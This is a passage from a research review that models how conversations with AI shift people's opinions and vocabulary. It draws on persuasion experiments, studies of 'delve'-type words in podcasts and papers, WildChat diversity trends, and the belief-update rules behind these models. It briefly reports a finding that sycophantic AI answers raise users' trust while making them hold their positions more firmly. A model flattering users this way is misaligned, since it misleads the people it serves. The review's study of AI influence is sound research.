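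The effect of repeated conversations could matter more than either number. Suppose someone discusses the same topic with an AI once a month, each conversation closes 26% of the remaining gap, and 17% of the accumulated shift fades each month. The shift just after each conversation would then level off at about two-thirds of the gap. With one conversation a year, it would level off at 28% of the gap and fade to 3% before the next conversation. Nobody has run this experiment. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could take part several times, but within each experiment every conversation was on a different topic.

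### Experiments in which both sides can change

In most persuasion experiments, the AI keeps to one position. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured how far the person and the AI each changed position. They recruited 266 people and had most of them debate GPT-4o for at least ten minutes on one of 50 contested topics, such as compulsory community service in schools. The model was instructed to argue against the person's initial position. A control group read a single opposing statement and could search the web. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model for its own rating of the topic, given the conversation.

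On a five-point scale, the chatbot changed its rating by 1.19 points on average and people changed theirs by 0.87. People in the control group, who read a short text instead of chatting, changed theirs by 0.75, so the chat itself added only 0.12, which was not statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely shifted, but their figures for the gap between the two sides suggest somewhat more movement. The gap fell by 1.75 points, from 3.46 to 1.71. The chatbot can account for at most 1.19 of that, so people must have moved towards it by at least 0.56 points on average, or 16% of the initial gap. The short text may have moved people nearly as far as the ten-minute debate did. Some of the 16% may also be ordinary variation in people's ratings, because the study had no group that saw no opposing argument.

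Only 73 of the 166 people who debated the chatbot reported a change of opinion. A model with the same influence weight for everybody therefore describes individuals poorly, even if it gives the right average. People were also less likely to change their stance in later exchanges than in earlier ones.

The chatbot closed about 35% of the gap. If both sides kept closing these shares of the gap, they would meet about a third of the way from the person's starting point to the chatbot's. The chatbot's shift is temporary, however, because it comes from the text of the conversation. Unless the product has a memory or the company trains on the exchange, the chatbot starts the next conversation from its original position, so the 35% is not an estimate of the retraining rate r. When the chatbot knew the person's background and earlier opinions, it closed slightly more of the gap (41%), and it again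 had no significant effect on people beyond that of the static text.

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, put people and AI agents into the same network. Each of 25 positions on a grid held a statement on whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease, with supporters on one half of the grid and opponents on the other. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at every position read the neighbouring statements, picked the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. The researchers ran the experiment with 200 people, with 100 people and 100 turns by the model Grok 4 Fast, and with Grok alone.

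Opinions moved closer together in all three versions. The variance of opinions started near 1 and fell to 0.45 with people only, to an average of 0.36 with Grok only, and to 0.20 in the mixed network, where opposing statements disappeared. But the researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each. Across the 21 Grok-only runs, the final variance had a standard deviation of about 0.3, judging by the published confidence interval, which is larger than the 0.25 difference between the human and mixed networks. Gaubert and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

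Their design also cannot be used to estimate a, because each participant appeared only once and reported what the group would accept, not what they believed. It resembles the chains of learners in the Bayesian models more than a population of people who change their minds. The wording of the task clearly affected Grok, whose final variance was 0.57 when the instructions asked for its own opinion and 0.36 when they asked for the group's likely consensus.

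### How far the results carry over to real use

Most experiments on opinions concern policies, and few concern deeper values. In their review of earlier research, Jiang and colleagues note that weakly held attitudes are fairly easy to shift, while moral beliefs and beliefs tied to a person's identity are much more resistant. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Landes and colleagues in which an AI changed people's moral stance, though according to the study's title, people do not defer blindly to AI moral advice. So *a* is probably smaller for values than for policy views, but no experiment has measured both in the same people with the same method.

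In the averaging rules, an AI that simply agrees with its user has no influence, because the gap y − x is zero. However, according to the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that sycophantic answers can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, while increasing their trust in the AI. Agreement seems to make people hold their positions more firmly, and modeling this requires a rule that also tracks confidence, such as the Bayesian ones.

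Most of the experiments also used an AI that researchers had made unusually one-sided. They told the persuasive models to persuade, used writing assistants that favoured one side, and designed the algorithm in the dot experiment to overestimate. Ordinary assistants usually stay closer to neutral, so the gap is smaller and the same value of a would produce smaller shifts. Paid participants also give an AI about 15 minutes of steady attention, which few people would give to a political message. On the other hand, the experiments lasted one or a few sessions, while ordinary users return for years.

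Knowing that an answer comes from an AI can make people more or less likely to adopt it, depending on what that tells them about the answer. In Glickman and Sharot's task, the label "AI" increased deference, presumably because people expect a machine to be good at counting sad faces. In *A moral Turing test*, people agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, on both non-moral questions and impersonal moral dilemmas. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was worse at correcting economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the biased writing assistant beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Perhaps people resist an argument they can recognise as partisan, but have no such argument to resist when the AI influences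 them through what they write themselves. The experiments on open argument therefore give some support to models in which users discount a biased AI, but those on co-writing do not.

### Values a modeller could use

The ranges in the table are rough conversions, and several depend on an assumed starting point.

| Quantity | Value | Basis | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| a per judgement | about 0.005 | Dots and faces (Glickman and Sharot) | The same measurement for opinions |
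| a per co-writing session | 0.15–0.25 | Essays on school tests (Dolan), if people start at 2–3 of 5 and the AI stands at 5 | Any follow-up after the session |
| a per persuasive conversation | 0.22–0.32 | Policy chats (Hackenburg and colleagues), if people start at 40–60 of 100 and the AI stands at 100 | The same measurement for an AI without instructions to persuade |
| a per debate with a chatbot that gives way | at least 0.12–0.16 | Gap between the two sides (Jiang and colleagues) | A group that meets no opposing argument |
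| Influence of an AI relative to a stranger | about 3 times | Policy chats and faces | A comparison with friends and family |
| Share of the shift lost per month (s, if anchoring is the cause) | 0.13–0.29 | Follow-up after about ten months (Hackenburg and colleagues) | More points in time, and whole communities exposed together |
| Independent learning w | none | – | A measure of how fast people adjust to new conditions without AI |
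| Retraining rate r | none | – | Records of how successive model versions follow their users |
| Effect of repeated conversations on one topic | none | – | The same people over months |
| a for moral values | none | – | Values and policy opinions measured in the same people |

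## Evidence of AI influence in everyday speech, writing and chat logs

Researchers have also looked for traces of AI influence outside the laboratory, in podcasts, news, scientific papers and chatbot logs. Most of this work tracks how often particular words appear. ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", unusually often, and archives show how often people used them before its release in November 2022.

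### Favourite words in unscripted speech

A scientist whose paper contains "delve" may have pasted it from ChatGPT, but someone who says it in an unscripted conversation chose the word themselves. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore studied podcasts in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*. The latest version covers 737,083 hours of talk up to April 2026, from English-language episodes that a classifier labelled as spontaneous.

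To find the words ChatGPT overuses, they had GPT models polish texts written before its release and compared word frequencies before and after the edit. They then estimated how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT, using a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of other words whose use had changed in the same way over the six years before the release. The mix excludes words that GPT models overuse or underuse. It also excludes close synonyms, since ChatGPT could have changed the use of "explore" along with that of "delve".

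The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" was above or below this estimate.

| Podcast category | 13–18 months after the release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample across categories | +9% | −35% |

The early rise in science and technology has a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. Of the 36 words GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common in these podcasts and eight became rarer. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with 28 false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT, the rise disappeared, so a long-running trend is an unlikely explanation. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer.

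They also tested the effect directly with 496 people who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud and used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed the pattern. When they later had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Chance would give 50%, because the researchers assigned the synonyms at random. The increase was therefore 13 of a possible 50 points, which gives an influence weight of 0.26, measured minutes after the game.

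Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a smaller shift in 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. They took equal numbers of episodes of each show from before and after 2022, and compared 20 AI-associated words with 87 synonyms. The AI-associated words rose by about 23% on average, and the synonyms by a statistically insignificant 3%. But the 23% average gives rare words almost as much weight as common ones. The published frequencies of the 20 words add up to 214 uses per million words before 2022 and 223 after, a rise of 4%, because common words such as "crucial" and "realm" declined. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 per million, a statistically insignificant increase that amounts to one extra "delve" in about 80 hours of talk. The mix of speakers also changed somewhat, as Lex Fridman's episodes got longer and his show's share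 of the words grew from 21% to 31%.

### Why "delve" declined again

Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI writing. Alternatively, speakers may have kept following the models, which had changed. When editing text, OpenAI's later models use "delve" less than people do, so a rule in which people average their own usage with the models' would also pull them below their old level. The timing favours avoidance, at least as an explanation of the initial decline. Use of "delve" in speech began to fall in mid-2024, a year before the release of GPT-5, in which the paper reports a markedly weaker preference for the word.

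Avoidance corresponds to a negative influence weight that appears when people recognise that a word comes from AI. The averaging rules do not capture this, because under them people only move towards the AI. Less conspicuous words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", kept their gains in frequency.

The same split appears in writing. Thelwall (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, tracked 80 terms in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI and found that some declined from 2024 to 2025 while others kept rising. "Underscore" was still spreading. According to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), it appeared in about 3% of full texts in the biomedical archive PubMed Central in 2022 and nearly 30% in 2025.

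### How much writing an AI has edited

In written text, favourite words mostly show how many authors use an AI. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated this share from 1.19 million papers. Their comparison series is each word's own trend from 2018 to 2022, extended to later years. In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", while the earlier trend predicted 33%. If an AI edited a share β of the abstracts and every edited abstract contained "these", then

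β = (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.25

If some AI-edited abstracts lack the marker word, the true share is higher than the estimate. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore searched for the set of marker words that gave the highest reliable lower bound. By the end of 2025, the result was 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers, counting a paper if any of its main sections showed signs of AI use. For 2024 abstracts, the result was 31%, more than twice the 13.5% that Nettasinghe and Zhao used in their medical case study. The 13.5% came from an older method that could only give a lower bound.

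The method assumes that people's own vocabulary has continued along its old trend, which is doubtful if speech has changed. Suppose authors who write without AI have picked up "these" from what they read, and 40% of their abstracts now contain it. The formula then gives 17% instead of 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect such effects to be smaller and slower than those of direct editing. Their estimates roughly agree with surveys in which scientists report their own use of AI.

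*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human–computer interaction conference, points out that changes in who writes can also look like changes in how people write. If more papers come from fields or countries where AI use is common, the average writing style shifts even though no author's style has changed.

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had a GPT model write the second half of news sentences in each language and compared its words with those of the original journalists. The 20 words that the model overused most in each language became 15.1% more common in news text between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, averaged over the languages. Words that the model and the journalists had used equally often became 4.5% rarer. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Since newsrooms may publish AI-written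 sentences, this does not show that journalists' own vocabulary changed.

The overall effect on vocabulary may still be small. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) identifies slightly over a thousand affected words among the tens of millions of distinct words in 2.5 million papers. That comparison understates the change, because most of the distinct words are presumably rare names and technical terms, while the affected words include everyday ones such as "good" and "happen", which are now used less often.

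### Why words say little about values

People's word choice and opinions can change independently. For example, supporters and opponents of school testing can both "underscore" their points. Participants in the picture game had no reason to prefer "cup" to "mug", so they could switch easily, but moral beliefs are much harder to change. The influence weight of 0.26 for words therefore can't be used to estimate the weight for values, even though it falls within the range from the persuasion experiments.

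The studies show that contact with an AI can affect people's language outside the conversation. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews research that links the overused words to training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. If that is right, training amplified the word preferences of a fairly small group of raters, which then spread through the model to podcast hosts. Values could spread the same way, but the spread of words like "delve" doesn't show that they do.

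Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training data, which bears more directly on the retraining models. The loss of independence in spoken vocabulary is tiny so far because the affected words are rare. It could be much larger in scientific prose, where AI may have edited most new papers.

### Sudden changes in what people write to chatbots

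Qiu and colleagues, whose theorem predicts lock-in when people and an AI trust each other too much, looked for early signs of it in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Its users got free access to GPT models through a website in exchange for sharing their chats. Qiu and colleagues used 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over about a year and removed 97,809 that looked like automated requests.

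A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "government research", and a clustering program arranged all 5.4 million of them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends and broad themes near the root. Most of the analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts that another model rated most closely related to morality, politics or religion. The main measure, lineage diversity, is

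D = 1 − log(M)/log(N)

Here N is the number of concepts in the tree. Any two concepts from users' messages have a smallest branch that contains both. M is the average, over all pairs, of N divided by the size of that branch. If the tree has a million concepts and each pair's smallest shared branch has 1,000, M is 1,000 and D is 0.5. D is 1 if all the concepts in the messages are unrelated and 0 if they are all the same.

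Because M is an average of ratios, a few very close pairs can dominate it. If one concept accounts for 5% of all mentions and the rest are unrelated, D is 0.43. If its share rises to 10%, D falls to 0.33, although the other 90% of mentions are as varied as before. A group of users who keep returning to one subject could therefore lower D considerably.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether diversity changed when the website switched to a new GPT version. They used a regression kink design, which fits separate curves to the data before and after the switch, then tests whether the trend bends at that date. Most other influences, such as a growing user base, change gradually and should not cause a bend at that date.

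The diversity of value-laden concepts turned downward at all three version switches with available data, and the paper describes the drops as sudden but sustained. The paper repeats the analysis with five other combinations of measure and data. The results were broadly consistent for two of the switches. For the third, to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, only two of the six analyses showed a significant decline, and one pointed towards an increase.

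Over the whole period, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that rises in diversity may reflect people discovering more uses for the chatbot. The GPT-4 data also have a four-month gap.

### Changed minds or different people

A population's messages can become less varied even if no individual changes. For example, if 100 early users each ask about many subjects, and 300 newcomers then join who mostly want help with the same kind of homework, diversity falls. If a new GPT version attracts such newcomers at once, the trend changes on the day of the switch. Users can also move between models. *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that GPT-4 had more conversations than GPT-3.5 from January 2024, shortly before the website adopted the last two versions.

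Qiu and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing each of the most active 1% of users with themselves, controlling for time, language and other factors. Diversity was lower after version switches in all six analyses, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. The p-value for their main measure was 0.07, with 181 users.

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. Across the whole user base, the share of conversations that asked for a simple fact fell from 62.4% to 49.2%, and the share that asked for generated text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. But individual users changed little, and the trends came mainly from people who joined later and used the chatbot differently from the start.

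Individual Copilot users pursued 10–30% fewer kinds of task and subject in the last quarter of their active days than in the first, as they settled into habits. This would lower diversity even if the chatbot did not influence anyone's ideas. WildChat's less active users showed the opposite pattern, so the effect may depend on the service.

Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat is far from typical. Its users resemble the most active Copilot users, and much of its later data consists of automated requests. It also identifies people imprecisely, using only a scrambled IP address.

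Even if individuals did change at the switch date, the cause would be unclear. Qiu and colleagues assume that a new version matters because developers trained it on more recent human data. But new versions also differ in other ways, and shorter or more cautious answers could also narrow what people ask next. People's questions also may not reflect their beliefs, since someone may ask about abortion ten times to prepare for a debate. Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occur.

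### How many people, and what returns to the models

An influence weight from an experiment applies only to people who consult an AI about the topic. If 40% of a population do so, and each closes 20% of the gap between their view and the AI's, the population's average closes 8% of it. Yakura and colleagues report that ChatGPT had over 100 million users within two months of its release, but the number of users does not measure how much influence each is exposed to. In the Copilot data, many people were active on only a few days, and a minority used Copilot very often. Hicke and Tomlinson's nine categories of purpose, such as looking up a fact or summarising a text, do not include asking for an opinion or advice, so the data do not measure how often people ask for either.

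Exposure to AI also differs between countries. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 37% of 2025 papers from mainly English-speaking countries contain traces of AI, compared with 72% of papers from other countries. The estimates range from 28% for the United Kingdom to 85% for South Korea.

There is much less public evidence of how people influence the next model. Yakura and colleagues describe ChatGPT's fine-tuning as opaque and proprietary, and Qiu and colleagues concede that OpenAI may not have trained on the conversations in WildChat, though they assume it trained on similar ones. One route is public, however, because researchers have fine-tuned other models on WildChat. Those models learn from unusually active users, so in the equations the AI would move towards these users' average position rather than the whole population's.

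The history of "delve" also casts doubt on the simple retraining rule, which can bring a model's use of the word down to the human level but not below it. Yakura and colleagues attribute the drop below that level to a reaction by OpenAI. For traits that people easily notice, developers' decisions may therefore matter more than user data.

### Following the same people

Hicke and Tomlinson use panel data, meaning repeated observations of the same individuals, but they track tasks rather than views. They note that most other studies that follow individual users cover small groups and ask about attitudes towards AI itself.

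A panel survey of values would ask the same people the same questions every few months, starting before some of them adopt an assistant. It would record which assistant they use and for which topics, and put the same questions to the assistant each time. People who don't use an assistant would be the comparison group. Suppose that in a year users move from 0.40 to 0.46 on some scale, similar non-users move from 0.40 to 0.43, and the assistant stands at 0.70. The users' extra 0.03 is a tenth of the initial 0.30 gap between them and the assistant. Repeated surveys would show whether that share grows, levels off or fades when people stop using the assistant, and answers from successive versions of the assistant would help to estimate r.

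People who choose to use an assistant may already be changing for other reasons, so randomized trials would make the comparison more reliable. Qiu and colleagues think that AI companies are best placed to run them, because they control the chatbots and have long records of use. They also suggest that outside researchers could give volunteers a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers at random.

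## How much the predictions depend on the assumed rule of belief change

A panel survey like this would supply numbers that the models lack. A modeller would still have to assume a rule of belief change to use those numbers, and rules that give the same prediction for the first conversation can give different predictions for later ones.

### One starting point, six forecasts

Suppose people's opinion on the rent question is 0.40, an AI's is 0.80, and people hear only the AI. Averaging people close a tenth of the gap between their opinion and the AI's at every step (a = 0.1). Anchored people give nine tenths of the weight to their original opinion (s = 0.9) and one tenth to the AI's. People with a threshold behave like averaging people but ignore any view more than 0.3 from their own. The AI either never changes or closes a tenth of its gap to people at every step (r = 0.1).

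| People | AI | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | fixed | 0.44 | 0.476 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Averaging | retrains | 0.44 | 0.472 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Anchored | fixed | 0.44 | 0.440 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Anchored | retrains | 0.44 | 0.436 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| With a threshold | fixed | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| With a threshold | retrains | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

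In the first step, averaging people move to 0.40 + 0.1·(0.80 − 0.40) = 0.44, and anchored people move to 0.9·0.40 + 0.1·0.80 = 0.44. Retraining makes no difference yet, because the AI is still at its starting value of 0.80.

After that the predictions differ. Averaging people keep moving until no gap is left, so they end at 0.80 if the AI stays there. If the AI moves at the same rate as they do, the two meet halfway. Anchored people stay at 0.44 unless the AI moves, because they make the same calculation at every step. If the AI retrains, it moves towards them until both hold the same position x, where x = 0.36 + 0.1·x, so x = 0.40.

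People who listen only to views within a threshold distance of their own start 0.40 away from the AI, so they ignore it. Retraining narrows the gap to 0.36, then 0.324, then 0.292, which is close enough for them to listen. Each side then moves half the remaining gap, which takes the people from their starting position of 0.40 to 0.40 + 0.146, or about 0.55, where they meet the AI.

A single-session experiment that measured 0.44 would therefore rule out a threshold of 0.3 but leave four possible forecasts between 0.40 and 0.80. The influence weight calculated from the session would be 0.1 in all four cases.

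The long-run result also depends on whether the same people respond to the AI each time. Suppose that at each step a tenth of people adopt the AI's view outright and the rest keep theirs. If it is the same tenth every time, the population's average exactly matches the path in the anchored rows. If a new tenth is chosen at random at each step, the average follows the path in the averaging rows.

### The assumptions that decide the outcome

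Two small additions to the example change the predictions again. In the right-hand column of the next table, the AI still retrains on people, but its developer also moves it 1% of the remaining distance towards 0.80 at every step. In the bottom row, people who average also learn from their own contact with the world (w = 0.05), which favours 0.20.

| People | AI that only copies people | AI with a weak lean towards 0.80 |
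|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchored | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Averaging and learning from the world | 0.20 | 0.29 |

**An anchor in people.** Anchored people end near 0.40 in both columns. The moderate amplification in the network model of AI editing depends on people having an anchor. With m = 0.9, the long-run shift is 10 times the one-off bias if people have no anchor, 1.9 times if their stubbornness is 0.3, and 0.11 times if it is 0.9. Without an anchor, the whole population would end at the AI's neutral point. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner's prediction that accurate platforms bring people closer together also depends on the anchor, which each round of predictions weakens.

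**A lean in the AI.** If people have no anchor and no contact with the world, even a very weak lean determines where they end up, and its strength affects only how long they take to get there. The two averaging populations in the table, one of which has an AI with a lean, are at 0.60 and 0.61 after 20 steps and at 0.60 and 0.70 after 150, so the lean's effect would be easy to miss in the first 20 steps. The DeepMind researchers' prediction that an assistant only delays people assumes an AI without a lean, and their prediction of lasting displacement comes from the version with developer-defined values. The final extreme positions in simulated societies of language models may also come from a lean, since every agent runs on the same model.

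**Evidence counted more than once.** The weights a and s don't show whether a person treats an AI's second answer as new information. This matters for factual beliefs. Suppose someone estimates from nine observations that 40% of adult children pay rent, and counts an AI's answer of 80% as one more observation. Their estimate becomes (9·40 + 80)/10 = 44%. If they recognise the AI's next answer as the same information, they stay at 44%. If they count it again, they move to 47%, reach 61% after ten answers, and continue towards 80%. Qiu and colleagues' theorem about lock-in depends on people counting the same information again. The false certainty in Chandra and colleagues' simulations does not depend on this, because their simulated user updates correctly and is wrong only about how the chatbot chooses its replies.

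**Correction by the outside world.** In the bottom row of the table, the final position doesn't depend on where people or the AI started. The steady lag in the DeepMind model, the equilibrium in Rogers' paradox and the settled accuracy in Le's model of copied knowledge all require some people to keep learning from the world. Anchored people can look the same as these learners. If learning from the world led people to 0.40, they would return to 0.40 once the AI had retrained, just as anchored people do. The two groups differ when conditions change, because only the learners adjust.

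Runaway drift also requires assuming that somebody moves past the position they are responding to, as people do in Hardt's recursion when k is above 1. The survey *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics (2023)* breaks each rule down into forces. DeGroot's averaging rule includes assimilation, which moves people towards a message, but not reinforcement, which would push them further in the direction they already lean.

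### Tests on people

Most experiments on opinion revision show people others' answers and record whether they change their own. According to Starnini and colleagues, Chacoma and Zanette found in 2015 that participants most often kept their opinion, less often compromised, and least often adopted the other view completely. The choice depended on how confident the two sides were, not on how far apart their opinions were, which counts against bounded confidence. But Balietti and colleagues found in a 2021 survey experiment on wealth redistribution that people converged more with a peer they felt close to, which supports bounded confidence. The two findings are compatible if how close people feel depends on more than the distance between their opinions.

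There is little support for rules in which people move away from views they dislike. Takács and colleagues tested in 2016 whether large disagreement or dislike of the source pushed people away, and found no reliable sign that either did. Participants were more likely to move towards the source than away from it. A follow-up in 2024 found weak evidence of repulsion, and only when there was both strong disagreement and ideological difference. Some field experiments do find repulsion. Bail and colleagues reported in 2018 that conservatives on Twitter could become more extreme after a bot exposed them to opposing content. Starnini and colleagues conclude that a model with such a backfire effect should explain why it occurs.

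*Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics* (Mei, Bullo and colleagues, 2019) compares two rules more directly. It uses data from online games in which six anonymous players estimated the number of dots in a picture or the share of it that was a certain colour. The players answered each of 30 questions three times and saw all six answers after every round. Mei and colleagues predicted each player's third answer from the second round, once as the average of the six answers and once as their median. For 71 players who estimated the number of dots, the median rule's typical error was 7.1%, compared with about 13% for averaging. For 55 players who estimated colours, the median rule's typical error was half that of averaging.

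Both rules follow from one formula. Suppose that a person finds disagreement uncomfortable and chooses the position z that minimises

Σⱼ cᵢⱼ·|z − xⱼ|^p

where cᵢⱼ is again the share of attention given to person j. If p is 2, the best choice is the average. If p is 1, it is the median. Under averaging, an opinion twice as far away pulls twice as hard, so one person who moves far enough can drag everybody else to any position. Mei and colleagues consider this unrealistic. They chose p = 1 as the neutral value because no widely accepted psychological theory favours a higher or a lower one.

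Part of the median rule's advantage may come from people who don't change their answers. When six players give six different answers, the rule predicts that the two who gave the middle answers will keep them. Averaging predicts that nearly everyone will change their answer at least a little. But the median rule still did better when Mei and colleagues gave both rules extra parameters for inertia or for attachment to the first answer, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

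The extra parameters greatly reduced the errors, but they did not describe lasting traits of the players and were not stable over time. This is a problem for models with anchors, because their simulations need each person's stubbornness to stay the same for the whole run. Tsirtsis and colleagues justify their choice of Friedkin and Johnsen's rule with seven earlier works that tested it on human groups or real-world data, including a study of book clubs and one of the negotiations for the 2015 Paris climate agreement. A rule with a separate stubbornness value for each person can fit such data well, but if the values change from one occasion to the next, a value measured in one session is a poor guide to the same person's stubbornness a year later.

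Starnini and colleagues distinguish calibration, estimating a model's parameters, from validation, testing its predictions. Much of the evidence for opinion rules comes from calibration. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics (2022)*, which reports an experiment with an online game, explains that validation is rare because models fitted to experimental data seldom make testable predictions about future data, and because experimenters cannot control some parameters. They cannot, for example, set a participant's threshold for listening. The researchers therefore tested a different model, by Martins, whose main parameter is easier to control. Proskurnikov and Tempo likewise wrote in 2017 that validation had received little attention and would need rigorous methods for identifying the rule behind the data.

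National surveys provide a rougher test. Gestefeld and colleagues found that the distribution of opinions in the European Social Survey hardly changes from year to year, although panel surveys show that individuals often change their minds. Many distributions have several peaks, up to five on some political topics, and complete consensus is rare. Plain averaging in a connected population would make the spread of opinions shrink over time, so the surveys are evidence against it as a complete account of how opinions change in society. The surveys don't show which rule should replace it, because anchors, thresholds and the median rule can all preserve several peaks.

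All of these tests concern how people influence each other, and the most precise ones concern dots and colours. Participants with no strong prior view also behave differently from those with one. Starnini and colleagues note that the two groups come from different kinds of experiment, which partly explains why researchers still disagree about how strongly a minority or a majority influences people. None of these tests shows which rule people follow when an AI they use every day takes a position on a moral question.

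Replacing averaging with the median rule would greatly change the predictions of models of AI influence. In a one-to-one conversation, a person would adopt the AI's view at once if they gave it more than half of their attention, and would never move towards it if they gave it less than half. A community that shares an opinion, and whose members give at least half of their attention to one another, would keep that opinion indefinitely, whatever an AI told them. Under averaging, any weight above zero is enough for an AI whose opinion never changes to win over everybody eventually.

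### Sensitivity analyses of the human–AI models

According to *Opinion formation and distribution in a bounded confidence model on various networks (2017)*, the choice of an opinion model and its parameters is arbitrary to a significant degree, and different choices can give qualitatively different results. In models that include an AI, researchers have mostly varied the parameters and not the rules of belief change.

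Tomašev and colleagues varied the AI's influence weight together with its retraining rate, with the rate of independent learning and with the strength of social influence. They kept the linear rule throughout and gave all simulated people the same parameters. They acknowledge that polarisation and backfire effects, which a linear rule leaves out, could strengthen or weaken the lock-in they describe. Tsirtsis and colleagues varied stubbornness and original opinions, and got similar results when they repeated their simulations on networks from Facebook and Google Plus. They also simulated a version in which people's stubbornness depends on their current opinion and their use of the AI depends on the social influence they receive. They leave other rules, such as bounded confidence, to future work.

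Some of that work takes only a short calculation. Suppose that users in the DeepMind model ignored any view more than 0.3 from their own. After the best values jump by one unit, a user moves towards them and away from the assistant's estimate. Each step widens the gap between user and assistant by at most w and closes a fraction a + r of it, so the gap never exceeds w/(a + r), which is 0.25 at the default settings. Because this is below 0.3, the user would never ignore the assistant's view, and the slow recovery would remain.

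That model would change much more if users also felt a constant pull of strength w towards the values they started with. They would then follow a steadily moving environment at half its speed, with or without an assistant, so their lag would grow without limit. The assistant would add a fixed distance to the lag, and that distance would matter less and less as the lag grew. In the published version, the assistant multiplies the entire lag. The warning about assistants is therefore strongest for people who would otherwise adapt fully.

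A threshold affects the network model of AI editing differently. Somebody at 0.40 would ignore an AI that openly held a view of 0.80, but would still be influenced by a friend's post that the AI had edited from 0.40 to 0.44, because a difference of 0.04 is well within the threshold. If nobody has an anchor, every later edit is small too, and the population moves to 0.80 without anyone meeting a view they would refuse to consider. Tsirtsis and colleagues' comparison of the AI with an invisible neighbour holds for averaging. Under bounded confidence, the AI has more influence than such a neighbour, because people at 0.40 would ignore a neighbour at 0.80.

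### Experiments that could tell the rules apart

The simplest step toward identifying which rule people follow is to expose them repeatedly to an AI that does not change its position. After ten sessions, averaging predicts 0.66 in the worked example and anchoring predicts 0.44. Two sessions are much less useful for telling the rules apart. If changes of opinion vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, researchers would need about 480 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one session and two under averaging (0.036), but only about 13 per group to detect the difference between one session and ten (0.22). These numbers assume that all sessions are equally persuasive, but a tenth conversation about rent may be less persuasive than the first.

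Repetition does not easily distinguish averaging from counting the AI's answer as new evidence each time, which predicts 0.61 after ten sessions. Contrary evidence would distinguish them. Under the second rule, someone who has counted the AI's answer ten times believes that they have 19 observations and gives a new one a weight of 1/20, while someone who has counted it once gives the new one a weight of 1/11. An averaging rule with constant weights predicts that both respond equally.

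Researchers could also vary the distance between the AI's position and the participant's. Under averaging or anchoring, the participant's first shift is 0.04 for an AI at 0.80 and 0.06 for one at 1.00. With a threshold of 0.3, both shifts are zero, but an AI at 0.65 shifts the participant by 0.025. If people in a group follow the median, an AI at 1.00 has the same effect as one at 0.80, as long as the AI is not itself the median in either case. Every design should record individual answers as well as averages.

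Withdrawing the AI shows what holds people in their new position. In the worked example, people who follow the averaging rule and stop after ten sessions stay at 0.66, because nothing else acts on them. People anchored to their earlier view fall back almost at once. People who learn from a world that favours 0.40 also return, but lose only 5% of the shift at each step. Friends who never used the AI could also cause a slow return. It would help to separate these explanations if the study included topics on which a control group changes its opinion during the study. On those topics, somebody who returns to their own earlier view is anchored, while somebody who moves to the control group's new position is following the world or other people.

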